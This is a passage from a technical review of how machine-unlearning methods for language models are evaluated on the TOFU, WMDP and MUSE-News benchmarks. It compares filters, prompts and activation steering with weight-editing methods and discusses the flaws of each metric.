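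Most of that result depends on blocking words by meaning. Forget quality fell to 0.003 without it, but was still 0.054 without exact phrase matching. In another variant, Deng and colleagues blocked every word of the stored answer instead of only its key phrases. The ROUGE-L score dropped from 0.391 to 0.018, far below the reference, but forget quality stayed at 0.1649. Two systems that write very different answers can therefore get the same score on the test.

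### What changes with more questions

GUARD failed the test on the larger forget sets. With Llama-2-7B, its forget quality was about 0.00002 on the 5% set and 0.0000006 on the 10% set, far below 0.05. Converting the p-values back into gaps between the two curves gives 0.25 for the 40-question set, where p was 0.1649, and about 0.24 for the 200-question set, where p was about 0.00002. GUARD was about equally far from the reference on both sets, but only the larger one had enough questions for the test to detect the difference.

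The weight-editing methods did not do much better on these sets. NPO with training on retained data passed the statistical test on the 5% set with a p-value of 0.178, but model utility fell from 0.62 to 0.30. On the 10% set, every method failed with Llama-2-7B.

Another method that works while the model generates text came much closer to the reference, at least on the 1% set. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* describes training a second model to remember the forget set and forget the rest, then subtracting its scores for each next token from the original model's. The paper reports a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% set's 40 questions. Because the method leaves the original model's weights unchanged, Yoon and colleagues class it with filters and prompts, not with removal.

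A filter that gives every sensitive question the same reply therefore fails the comparison with the reference, but a method that adjusts answer probabilities can pass it without changing the weights.

### TOFU without its reference

Some later work omits even this test. Yoon and colleagues point out that several papers use TOFU's questions without the retrained reference, and cite two from 2025. These papers count a model as having forgotten when it no longer reproduces the correct answers, which a filter can achieve by refusing to answer.

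*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) also evaluates on TOFU without the retrained reference. ICCU is a guardrail for deletion requests that arrive one after another. It groups the forget questions by meaning, and a language model writes a refusal rule for each group. The operator can then delete the questions. When a new question falls close to one of the groups, the language model reads the three nearest rules and decides whether to refuse. Pan and Wang report refusal rates and ROUGE-L, and present a ROUGE-L score near zero on forget questions as success, although the retrained reference scored about 0.4 in Deng and colleagues' experiments.

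Pan and Wang also adapted two guardrails from Thaker and colleagues to check the question instead of the answer. The prompted filter always gets the names from all three forget sets. The table gives the share of questions each system refused, so a lower number is better on the retain set.

| Filter | 1% forget | 1% retain | 5% forget | 5% retain | 10% forget | 10% retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
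| Llama-2-7B, prompted | 0.225 | 0.032 | 0.185 | 0.026 | 0.180 | 0.018 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 0.675 | 0.179 | 0.495 | 0.167 | 0.507 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3-8B with a trained classifier layer | 1.000 | 0.097 | 1.000 | 0.048 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| ICCU with Llama-3-8B | 0.975 | 0.075 | 0.940 | 0.039 | 0.925 | 0.006 |

The prompted Llama-2-7B filter let about four in five forget questions through here, whereas in Thaker and colleagues' experiment it blocked nearly everything on the larger sets. The two set-ups differ in the wording of the prompt, the list of names and the text the filter reads, so the cause is uncertain. A small model's results as a filter evidently depend a good deal on such details.

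The classifier's refusals on the 1% and 5% retain sets are probably not real errors. TOFU's largest forget set contains the smaller ones, so the retain set for the 1% task still includes 18 authors whom the classifier had learned to block for the 10% task. These authors make up 9% of that retain set, close to the 9.7% it refused.

Its perfect score on forget questions calls for more caution. Pan and Wang attribute it partly to overfitting, since the classifier was trained on labelled forget and retain data. When the questions were reworded, it still refused at least 92% of those about forgotten authors. When they were translated, however, its refusal rate on the 10% set fell to 49% in French, 11% in Russian and 7% in Chinese. ICCU, which compares questions using a multilingual model, stayed above 90% in all three languages, but in Chinese it also refused 28% of the questions about retained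 authors.

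## WMDP: filters on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge

TOFU tests whether a model can forget invented facts that the benchmark's designers taught it. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, concerns real knowledge that a model picked up from its training data, so it has no reference model retrained without that knowledge and no statistical test. Its main score is the share of multiple-choice questions a model gets right. On this score, a simple filter did clearly worse than RMU, the weight-editing method published with the benchmark. Later guardrails matched or beat RMU, but mostly after learning from the test questions or from others in the same format.

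### Four options and a target of 25%

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) aims to measure whether a model has knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computer networks. Publishing questions about the most dangerous details would be risky, so the benchmark covers less sensitive knowledge that leads up to those details or is closely related to them. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. One version of the paper reports 4,157 questions, but the released set has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). By Pan and Wang's count, 1,273 of these are about biology, 1,987 about cybersecurity and 408 about chemistry.

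To check that the public questions were a fair proxy, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

Every question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The evaluation software shows the model the question with options A to D and takes the letter the model scores highest as the next token. An unlearning method does well if accuracy on WMDP falls to about 25% while accuracy on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, stays the same. Li and colleagues paid particular attention to four MMLU subjects close to the hazardous material: college biology, virology, college computer science and computer security. They also used MT-Bench, a test of conversation, to check that the model was still fluent.

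Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. They wanted to remove that knowledge because users can get around filters and trained refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. A jailbreak could not extract knowledge the model no longer had, although they acknowledge that anyone with the weights could train it back in.

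Li and colleagues also did not let the unlearning method use WMDP's questions, because they wanted methods that generalize from limited samples. RMU's examples of what to remove come from biology papers and from documents on GitHub, a site for sharing code. One version of the paper calls the method CUT, and *Exploration Hacking* treats the two names as equivalent. Li and colleagues applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity but not to chemistry, where they were less sure that the gain in safety would justify the loss of general ability.

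### A filter that asks two questions

The output filters that worked on TOFU looked for an author's name in the answer. On WMDP, the whole answer may be "B", so a filter that sees only the answer can't tell a question about weapons from one about cell biology. An output filter could also read the question. Thaker and colleagues did this in their position paper with the TOFU keyword match, which then missed only about one of the 400 questions in the largest forget set. Most of its earlier misses must therefore have come from answers that left out the author's full name. On WMDP, though, all the useful information is in the question, so the filter may as well run before the model answers.

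Thaker and colleagues tried two guardrails on Zephyr-7B, an open model that Li and colleagues had also used. The prompting baseline put one sentence before every question: "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly." The input filter used Llama-2-7B to sort the questions in two steps:

1. The filter model checks whether the question involves topics such as biology and computer science. If not, the question goes to the main model unchanged.
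2. If it does, the filter model checks whether the question would suit a general college exam in those subjects. If not, the main model receives it with the instruction to give a random incorrect answer.

Without the first step, the filter would flag a history question as unsuitable for a biology exam, and the system would give a wrong answer by design.

The first table gives the percentage of WMDP questions answered correctly, where lower is better. SSD is an older weight-editing method that weakens the parameters most important for the forget set. The last row is for a trained classifier, discussed below.

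| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 33.8 |
| Prompting baseline | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 |
| Two-step input filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 |
| Trained classifier, held-out questions | 31.7 | 39.8 | 34.8 |

The second table gives the results on retained abilities, where higher is better. All columns except MT-Bench are percentages.

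| Method | College biology | Virology | College computer science | Computer security | All of MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 68.1 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| RMU | 63.2 | 25.9 | 49.0 | 45.0 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| SSD | 46.5 | 38.0 | 35.0 | 52.0 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| Prompting baseline | 54.9 | 41.6 | 33.0 | 66.0 | 46.1 | 6.81 |
| Two-step input filter | 66.7 | 48.2 | 54.0 | 64.0 | 56.6 | 6.48 |
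| Trained classifier, held-out questions | 69.4 | 49.4 | 46.0 | 66.0 | 54.1 | 6.45 |

The filter did worse than RMU on biology and cybersecurity. It closed about 42% of the gap between the unchanged model's score and chance on biology and about 35% on cybersecurity, while RMU closed more than 80% on both. Li and colleagues never used RMU to unlearn chemistry, so the filter's ten-point advantage there, which Thaker and colleagues point out, is little evidence that it works better than RMU.

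The filter did better on the related MMLU subjects. RMU cut virology accuracy to chance and computer security accuracy by 20 points, while the filter lowered them by four points and one point, respectively. Li and colleagues write that their method removes too much introductory knowledge in these two fields. It is unclear how much it should remove without a retrained reference model. Thaker and colleagues argue in their position paper that if retained questions overlap with the forgotten material, effective unlearning should lower the retained score somewhat. RMU's high overall MMLU score is also fragile, since changing one wrong answer option per question can sharply lower it.

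The filter scored within three points of SSD, another weight-editing method, on all three WMDP subjects and 16 points higher on MMLU. Thaker and colleagues report that their guardrails also beat LLMU and SCRUB, two more weight-editing methods from Li and colleagues' comparison, on every measure except SCRUB's biology score. The benchmark results are therefore no evidence that these three methods removed more knowledge than the filter, which removes none. RMU's lower scores distinguish it from this filter, but they don't prove that it removed knowledge either.

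### How much depends on the instruction

The prompting baseline's results depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, told Zephyr-7B that it knew nothing about the subject and should answer questions on it incorrectly. Biology accuracy fell from 64.2% to 63.2%, and MMLU fell by one point. The sentence about weapons that Thaker and colleagues used had lowered biology accuracy by 15 points and MMLU by 12. A weak result from one prompt is therefore poor evidence that prompting fails on a benchmark.

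Liu and colleagues gave their instruction to four larger models too:

| Model | Biology, unchanged | Biology, instructed | MMLU, unchanged | MMLU, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.2 | 63.2 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 76.2 | 43.0 | 72.8 | 61.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B (47B) | 71.6 | 46.4 | 67.7 | 61.9 |
| Mixtral-8x22B (141B) | 77.3 | 56.4 | 73.9 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat (236B) | 76.5 | 54.4 | 74.7 | 71.2 |

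All four larger models followed the instruction better than Zephyr-7B, which partly fits the pattern in the Harry Potter experiments. But the effect did not keep growing with model size, and the model whose biology score fell most also lost most on MMLU. With RMU, Yi-34B scored 31.0% and the smaller Mixtral scored 32.0%, well below the scores with the instruction.

Telling a model to answer wrongly is also a poor way to reach the 25% target. A model that knew every answer and obeyed perfectly would score zero, and a score that far below chance would be a sign that it still knew the answers.

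### A classifier trained on half of the test

Thaker and colleagues also trained a classifier of the kind they had used on TOFU. They first trained it on the articles that Li and colleagues supply for unlearning, but it did no better than chance on the multiple-choice questions, probably because scraped articles look different from exam questions. So they combined questions from WMDP and MMLU, trained the classifier on half and tested it on the other half. Biology accuracy on the held-out questions dropped to 31.7%, almost the same as RMU's 31.2%, and virology accuracy fell by only three points. Cybersecurity accuracy remained at 39.8%, far above RMU's 28.2%.

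The classifier had not just memorized its training questions. Biology accuracy was 32.8% on the full set, which included those questions, so the filter did slightly worse there than on the held-out half. The classifier had evidently learned features that many WMDP questions share and MMLU questions lack. These may include hazardous content, question length or the writers' style. A random split can't distinguish these explanations, because both halves come from the same two sources.

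RMU did not have this advantage because it never used the questions. Thaker and colleagues first defended their setup as realistic because a company could train its filter on the questions that real users send. That is a fair point about deployment, but few of those questions would look like WMDP's. In the position paper, they reported the same results "with caution" because the classifier needs access to the test questions to do well. They see a wider problem with benchmarks that have no held-out questions, since the easiest way to build a good guardrail is then to fit it to the test.

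### The word "college"

ECO, the method that Liu and colleagues proposed, leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small trained classifier decides whether a question falls within the subject to be forgotten. If it does, the system adds random noise to the question's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens, so the model answers a garbled question. Liu and colleagues preferred this to a fixed refusal because a model that had never learned the material would be unlikely to give one.

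They set the strength of the noise by trial. Let σ be the strength and d(σ) the gap between the model's score under that noise and the score they want. They measure the gap at a slightly higher and a slightly lower strength, and then move σ in the direction that shrinks it:

$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma-\eta\,\frac{d(\sigma+\mu)-d(\sigma-\mu)}{2\mu}$$

Here μ is the size of the trial change and η controls how far σ moves. For multiple-choice questions, Liu and colleagues can use random guessing as the target score. They tune for an accuracy near 25% on the flagged questions, so reaching it isn't independent evidence that the system resembles a model without the knowledge. They tuned the noise on 100 synthetic questions with Zephyr-7B and reused the setting on other models, 100 in all. Zephyr-7B scored 24.7% on biology, 24.4% on cybersecurity and 26.5% on chemistry, and MMLU accuracy did not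 change.

This result requires a classifier that almost never makes a mistake. In the paper's first version, Thaker and colleagues traced the classifier's accuracy to a header that the evaluation software automatically puts before each question. The header introduces multiple-choice questions and names their subject. The MMLU subjects generally included the word "college", as in "college biology", and the WMDP subjects did not. The classifier had learned to separate the two sets by this word. When they removed the header, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than random.

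Many of the MMLU training questions had no subject in the header, so a classifier could have treated any named subject as a sign of WMDP. Liu and colleagues added MMLU questions with subjects to prevent this, but the classifier could still use the name of the subject to identify WMDP questions.

In the later version of their paper, Liu and colleagues accept the criticism and credit Thaker and colleagues with finding the problem. Liu and colleagues used a large language model to turn WMDP's supplied articles into 3,000 synthetic questions, added synthetic questions modelled on MMLU, and then trained a new classifier without the header. Thaker and colleagues note that their finding concerns version 1.

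The new training data also offer a way around the problem that made Thaker and colleagues' first classifier fail. A developer can use articles rewritten as exam questions to train a filter to recognize exam questions, without using any from the real test. The developer still has to know the test's format in advance.

The corrected classifier's accuracy is less certain. The later version reports error rates of about 1% or less for a WMDP classifier trained on synthetic questions, but these rates may belong to the older classifier, because the table of dataset sizes still lists 300 synthetic forget questions, not 3,000. Better evidence comes from a test on forget questions that people had reworded, surrounded with other text or cut down to keywords. After extra training on machine-made rewordings, the classifier missed about 1% of these, and 3.5% of those wrapped in jailbreak-like text.

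### ICCU's results in 2026

ICCU, which groups forget questions by meaning and writes a refusal rule for each group, brings newer models' scores close to chance. Pan and Wang had each method unlearn biology, cybersecurity and chemistry one after another, then measured accuracy. The table shows some of their results as percentages. O³ is a weight-editing method designed for such sequences of requests. The ICCU rows are for the version that runs as a separate filter.

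| Model and method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, unchanged | 69.7 | 42.0 | 51.5 | 60.6 |
| NPO | 27.9 | 26.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 |
| RMU | 29.3 | 27.7 | 25.5 | 26.4 |
| O³ | 25.6 | 26.7 | 23.2 | 49.8 |
| ICCU | 25.6 | 25.4 | 27.5 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, unchanged | 79.6 | 57.9 | 59.1 | 74.7 |
| NPO | 26.3 | 27.1 | 24.4 | 25.1 |
| RMU | 46.1 | 42.5 | 39.9 | 59.9 |
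| O³ | 25.6 | 26.7 | 23.0 | 61.9 |
| ICCU | 27.1 | 26.5 | 26.6 | 73.1 |

On these numbers a guardrail beats RMU outright, which Thaker and colleagues' filter had not done. Two features of the experiment weaken the comparison.

RMU did unusually badly, reducing MMLU to chance on Llama-3-8B, whereas it had lowered the score by one point on Zephyr-7B. In the benchmark study *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) ran RMU on the same Llama model for biology alone and got a biology accuracy of 27% and an MMLU score of 60%. RMU therefore does not always ruin this model, and the damage in Pan and Wang's experiment probably comes from the three rounds of unlearning or from how they tuned the method.

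ICCU also appears to have formed its groups from the test questions. Pan and Wang give the sizes of the three unlearning requests as 1,273, 1,987 and 408 items, exactly the numbers of questions in WMDP. If it did, ICCU was tested on the same questions it had grouped. It didn't need to store each one, since about a dozen groups were enough for biology, but the test is still weak evidence of how well it would recognize hazardous questions from other sources.

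Pan and Wang's version of Thaker and colleagues' prompted filter had no such examples to learn from. With Llama-3-8B, it refused 40% of biology, 64% of cybersecurity and 33% of chemistry questions, and wrongly refused 15% of MMLU questions. With Qwen3-14B, a larger and newer model, it refused more biology and chemistry questions but wrongly refused 28% of MMLU. With either model, ICCU refused over 93% of the questions in every WMDP subject and about 3% of MMLU. In these experiments, the guardrails that brought accuracy close to chance on all three subjects had learned from WMDP questions or imitations of them.

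ICCU's accuracies also depend on how the scoring treats a refusal. With Llama-3-8B it refused 96.8% of the biology questions, so if refusals counted as wrong, accuracy could not exceed 3.2%. If each refusal instead counts as a random guess, the expected accuracy is

$$0.968\times 25\% + 0.032\times 69.7\% \approx 26.4\%$$

which is close to the reported 25.6%. The same calculation for Qwen3-14B gives 27.2%, against a reported 27.1%. So the scores probably reflect a convention under which a system that openly declines to answer looks the same as one that has no idea.

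### Different answers behind the same letter

Multiple-choice accuracy is still a common way to measure forgetting on WMDP. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses it for a new method that scores lower than RMU. Fan and colleagues examined what this measure misses by testing 12 weight-editing methods on Llama-3-8B, having the model first choose a letter, as usual, and then answer in its own words.

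The written answers were graded with an entailment score. A separate model trained on natural language inference checks whether the correct answer follows from what the unlearned model wrote, and the score is the share of questions for which it does. The score was 0.70 before unlearning, and a lower score means the answers reveal less of the knowledge.

NPO and RMU seemed equally effective when the models answered by letter, with biology accuracies of 28% and 27%. Their written answers had entailment scores of 0.02 and 0.16, so the RMU model still wrote the correct answer to about one question in six. Judging the answers with a larger inference model or GPT-4o-mini gave similar results.

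NPO's lower score does not by itself show better forgetting. On one biosecurity question, both unlearned models changed the correct B to D. When they had to write an answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string of characters, and the RMU model produced a nonsensical sentence. Fan and colleagues examined the scores each model gave to possible next tokens and found that NPO had lowered all four letters to similarly low values, so its choice of D meant little. RMU had changed the order of the letters but otherwise stayed closer to the original model. NPO also damaged performance on other subjects. It scored 46% on MMLU against RMU's 60%, and it did much worse than RMU on written tests of instruction following and mathematics problem solving.

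Multiple-choice scoring can also make an unlearning method look less effective than its written answers do. Fan and colleagues found that methods that train the model to decline questions from the forget set lowered multiple-choice accuracy less than other methods did. But the written answers from one of them, IDK+AP, had an entailment score of only 0.07. A model can learn to write "I don't know" and still rank the right letter highest when the software compares only A to D.

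Written answers therefore separate weight-editing methods that score alike on multiple-choice questions, but they would not expose a guardrail. A refusal does not entail the correct answer, so a filter that caught every hazardous question would have an entailment score of zero. Output filters, which had no content to check on WMDP, would also become usable again with written answers. The 12 methods in Fan and colleagues' study all change the weights, so the study does not show how the filters in this section would perform.

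## MUSE-News: an output filter that meets three of four criteria

WMDP has no retrained reference, and its scores depend only on a model's answers. MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) does have a retrained reference, and one of its scores, PrivLeak, uses the probabilities a model assigns to the forgotten text. On the benchmark's news articles, an idealized output filter meets three of the four main criteria but fails on PrivLeak, because the model behind the filter has not changed. A good PrivLeak score is harder to interpret, because both a ruined model and a system that leaves the weights unchanged can get one.

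### News articles and two scores based on answers

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) randomly divides BBC articles from after August 2023 into a forget set, a retain set and a holdout set that is not used for training. Llama-2-7B came out before the articles did, so it could not have learned them. Fine-tuning it on the forget and retain sets produced the model to be unlearned, and fine-tuning it on the retain set alone produced the retrained reference. The forget set has about 0.8 million tokens, roughly five times as many as TOFU's. A second corpus, Books, uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and a fan wiki about them as the retain set.

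The random split makes News harder to filter than the earlier benchmarks. A filter can look for an author's name on TOFU and for a hazardous subject on WMDP, but no similar feature separates one BBC article from another. A working filter for News would have to recognize the individual articles or their contents.

Verbatim memorization measures copying. The model receives the first l tokens of a passage x from the forget set and continues it, and ROUGE-L measures the overlap with the real continuation:

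$$\mathrm{VerbMem}(f)=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{forget}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{forget}}}\mathrm{ROUGE}\big(f(x_{[:l]}),\,x_{[l+1:]}\big)$$

Here f is the model and f(·) is the text it writes. Knowledge memorization uses questions instead. GPT-4 wrote each question q from a random excerpt, and its answer a had to be a short phrase that appeared word for word in the excerpt. One question asks what position the MP Stuart McDonald has been appointed to, and the answer is "The SNP's new treasurer". The score is the average overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones:

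$$\mathrm{KnowMem}(f,D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,a)\in D}\mathrm{ROUGE}\big(f(q),a\big)$$

A lower score is better when D is the forget set. On the retain set, the same formula measures utility, so a higher score is better. Published tables usually show both scores multiplied by 100.

Two of the six criteria are based on how the utility score changes with larger forget sets and successive deletion requests. In Lee and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent, NPO and their variants lost utility both as the forget set grew from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens and when four deletion requests arrived in sequence. The guardrail comparison below covers only the other four criteria.

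### The membership test behind PrivLeak

A membership inference test is meant to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. Models usually assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. Lee and colleagues use a test called Min-K% Prob, which takes the K% of tokens in a passage to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities and averages their log-probabilities. An article usually contains a few words, such as an unusual name or figure, that are improbable under a model that hasn't seen the article but fairly probable under one that has memorized it.

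The test scores how familiar each forget and holdout article is to the model, and the AUC (area under the curve) summarizes how well these scores separate the two sets. In MUSE, the AUC is the chance that a random forget article scores as less familiar than a random holdout article. A model trained on neither set should have an AUC of about 0.5. The model trained on the forget set has an AUC close to 0, because the forget articles almost always score as more familiar. If unlearning makes the forget articles score as less familiar than articles the model was not trained on, the AUC approaches 1.

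PrivLeak compares this value with the reference's:

$$\mathrm{PrivLeak}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}(f_{\text{unlearn}})-\mathrm{AUC}(f_{\text{retrain}})}{\mathrm{AUC}(f_{\text{retrain}})}$$

PrivLeak is a percentage, and Lee and colleagues accept values from −5% to 5%. The lowest possible value is −100%. The retrained reference has an AUC of 0.47 on News, so the highest is about (1 − 0.47)/0.47, or 113%. A large negative value means the model still shows signs of having been trained on the forget articles. A large positive value also leaks information, because anyone who notices that a model assigns certain articles abnormally low probability can infer that its developer tried to remove them.

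### The filter's results

Deng and colleagues ran their guardrails on MUSE-News in 2025 and took most of the weight-editing results from an earlier paper. The table shows the relevant rows.

| Method | Verbatim memorization | Forget knowledge | Retain knowledge | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 |
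| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| NPO with training on retained data | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 105.8 |
| WHP, MUSE's version | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 109.6 |
| Output filter | 1.1 | 0.3 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Prompting baseline | 15.4 | 47.9 | 55.2 | −99.6 |
| In-context unlearning | 10.7 | 19.7 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| GUARD | 4.3 | 4.9 | 55.2 | 109.6 |

The output filter is again the hypothetical one that catches every leak and answers "I'm not sure". That reply has almost no words in common with a news article, so both forgetting scores are close to zero. The retain-knowledge score matches the unchanged model's because Deng and colleagues assumed the filter would never raise a false alarm. The filter therefore meets both forgetting criteria and the utility criterion, while none of the weight-editing methods in the table meets all three.

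The prompting baseline passes on verbatim memorization but fails on forget knowledge, where its score of 47.9 is well above the reference's 33.1. Lee and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 26.8 to 39.5 for the reference, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Another prompting method, in-context unlearning, does pass, meeting the same three criteria as the filter. It puts examples before the user's question, first items from the forget set with wrong answers and then other items with correct ones.

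All four guardrails score exactly 55.2 on retained questions, so Deng and colleagues probably applied them only to the forget set, as in their Harry Potter experiment.

A real filter could come close to this ideal on the benchmark's own questions. GUARD's trained classifier for News questions made no errors on the original wording. It missed 1% of forget questions when they were reworded and about 4% when they came with irrelevant text, and it wrongly flagged about 0.6% of questions from general benchmarks. But Deng and colleagues trained it on questions about the forget and retain articles, so these error rates are less informative about questions other people might ask.

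MUSE's version of WHP leaves out the name substitutions. It fine-tunes only the reinforced model and combines its predictions with the original model's during text generation. Lee and colleagues call it a test-time technique.

### Why the filter's PrivLeak does not move

The filter's PrivLeak is −99.8, the same as the unchanged model's. PrivLeak is computed with Min-K% Prob, which runs an existing article through the model and records how probable each token was. An output filter acts on finished answers, so it doesn't change these probabilities. The prompting baseline scores −99.6, probably because its instruction precedes the article and can shift the probabilities slightly.

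Arguably, the test should apply to the whole system rather than the model inside it. With a perfect filter, the system has zero probability of producing a forgotten article. Every forget article would then be less probable than every holdout article, so the AUC would be 1 and PrivLeak would be about 113. The filter fails whether the test is applied to the system or the model, but PrivLeak has opposite signs in the two cases. Zero probabilities also make TOFU's truth ratio undefined.

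GUARD's score of 109.6 is close to this upper limit and corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98. Deng and colleagues describe privacy leakage as a limitation of their method. The leakage probably occurs because GUARD penalizes forbidden words during generation. On MUSE-News, the forbidden words were either all the words of the stored answer or the first half of them, so the penalty makes the original text extremely improbable.

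PrivLeak therefore detects guardrails that score as excellent on two other MUSE metrics. However, computing it requires the probabilities that the model assigns to a text chosen by the tester. The developer or an auditor could get these, but an outsider could not under Thaker and colleagues' threat model, in which users see only answers.

### Scores below the reference's

MUSE is meant to reward unlearned models that behave like the retrained reference model, and Lee and colleagues say that any metric should ideally do this. Yet lower values on the two forgetting scores are usually treated as better. Yoon and colleagues point out that, of MUSE's first three criteria, only PrivLeak compares the unlearned model directly with the reference.

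As on TOFU, the reference scores well above zero. It gets 20.8 on verbatim memorization, since any fluent continuation of a news story will share some words with the real one. It gets 33.1 on forget knowledge, probably because some questions reveal part of their answers and some retained articles cover the same events.

Measuring distance from the retrained reference model changes the ranking. On forget knowledge, the filter scores 32.8 points below the reference, slightly further away than the unchanged model, which scores 30.8 points above it. The prompting baseline, which failed the criterion, is only 14.8 points away. On verbatim memorization, it is 5.4 points away, compared with 19.7 for the filter. Prompting therefore resembles a model never trained on the articles more closely than the filter does. It still reveals much of their content, so it isn't a better way to protect them.

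Some researchers adapt their unlearning method to the way a benchmark scores it. *GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) calculates a single change to the weights instead of fine-tuning. For TOFU and MUSE, which score the text a model generates, the change makes the forget set's actual next tokens less probable. For WMDP, which scores the choice of a letter, it pushes the model's internal activations towards a random direction, because lowering the probability of content words would have little effect.

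### Collapsed models with good forgetting scores

Gradient ascent and NPO have perfect forgetting scores in the table, but both score zero on retain knowledge. The resulting models no longer give usable answers about any of the articles, so they have not forgotten selectively. A model that produces nonsense gets the same zero on the forget set as one that writes sensibly about everything except the forgotten articles.

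Their PrivLeak scores are misleading too. At 17.0 and 15.0, they are the closest to zero of any unlearning method in the table. In Lee and colleagues' own run, gradient ascent scored 5.2, just outside the accepted range. That corresponds to an AUC of about 0.49, as one would expect from a model so damaged that it predicts forget and holdout articles equally badly. Lee and colleagues report in their abstract that only one algorithm avoids severe privacy leakage. This must be gradient ascent, which had lost all its utility, because every other method in their News results has a PrivLeak above 24 or below −95.

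*Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) reports that the weight-editing methods that push verbatim memorization on MUSE-News below the reference's level also lose substantial retain knowledge. The filter also gets below that level, and it avoids this loss only because it does not act on retained questions.

MUSE doesn't measure fluency, as Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, so utility is its only indirect sign of collapse. Other researchers have tried to make collapse harder to overlook. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) rescales forgetting, privacy and utility to a range from 0 to 1 and combines them as a geometric mean. A collapsed NPO model scored 1.0 on both forgetting and privacy but zero overall, because its utility was zero. *LLM Unlearning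 Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measures how much unlearning raises a model's perplexity (how badly it predicts text) on forgotten news, retained news and Wikipedia. A large rise on the last two counts as pure damage. The paper sorts methods into those that barely change the model and those that damage it everywhere.

Neither remedy exposes an output filter, which leaves utility and perplexity unchanged.

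### Membership tests on dated articles

Deng and colleagues caution against relying too much on PrivLeak, partly because MUSE-News depends on dates. In a membership test, a difference in time or style can look like a difference in training. If all the forget articles came from September and all the holdout articles from December, a model trained on other September news might predict the forget articles better without having trained on any of them. Results can also vary with how researchers split the data.

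The design of MUSE-News reduces the first problem. All three sets come from the same source and period, and the split is random. The retrained reference's AUC of 0.47 is close to chance, which suggests that the forget and holdout articles themselves do not differ much. PrivLeak is also measured relative to that value. The caution therefore gives no reason to doubt the filter's PrivLeak of −99.8, which reflects an AUC of almost 0.

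Small differences in PrivLeak may not be meaningful, because the score for the same method varies between papers. Gradient ascent's PrivLeak on News is 5.2 in Lee and colleagues' results, 17.0 in Deng and colleagues' table and 18.6 in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*. The last two scores each exceed the first by more than the width of the accepted range, which runs from −5 to 5. Lee and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the other three scores but not for PrivLeak.

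The model was also fine-tuned on five passes through the forget articles, which made them easy for the test to detect. A text that appeared only once among trillions of training tokens would probably be much harder to detect, so a low leakage score would be less reassuring.

### GUARD-IT: a near-zero PrivLeak with unchanged weights

Turani and colleagues' method, GUARD-IT, is unrelated to GUARD despite the name. It changes the model's activations while it answers and never changes its weights. Before use, it sorts the forget documents into groups by meaning, runs them through the model and stores the average activation of each group at one layer. It also stores an average for the retain set. When a question arrives, the system proceeds as follows:

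1. A small separate model compares the question with the groups. If none is similar enough, the main model answers normally.
2. If one or more groups match, the system averages their stored activations and subtracts the part that points in the same direction as the retain set's average. The remainder represents what is specific to the forgotten material.
3. The system pushes the model's activation away from that direction and restores its original length, so only its direction changes.

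The third step is

$$h'=\big(h-\alpha\hat v\big)\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h-\alpha\hat v\rVert}$$

where h is the activation, v̂ is the direction from the second step, rescaled to a typical activation's length, and α is the strength of the push. Turani and colleagues used an α of 1.0 on News and 0.8 on Books.

| Corpus and model | Verbatim memorization | Forget knowledge | Retain knowledge | PrivLeak |
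|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| News, GUARD-IT | 19.9 | 0.7 | 55.3 | −1.0 |
| Books, no unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 | −57.5 |
| Books, retrained reference | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| Books, GUARD-IT | 10.6 | 0.5 | 69.6 | −25.5 |

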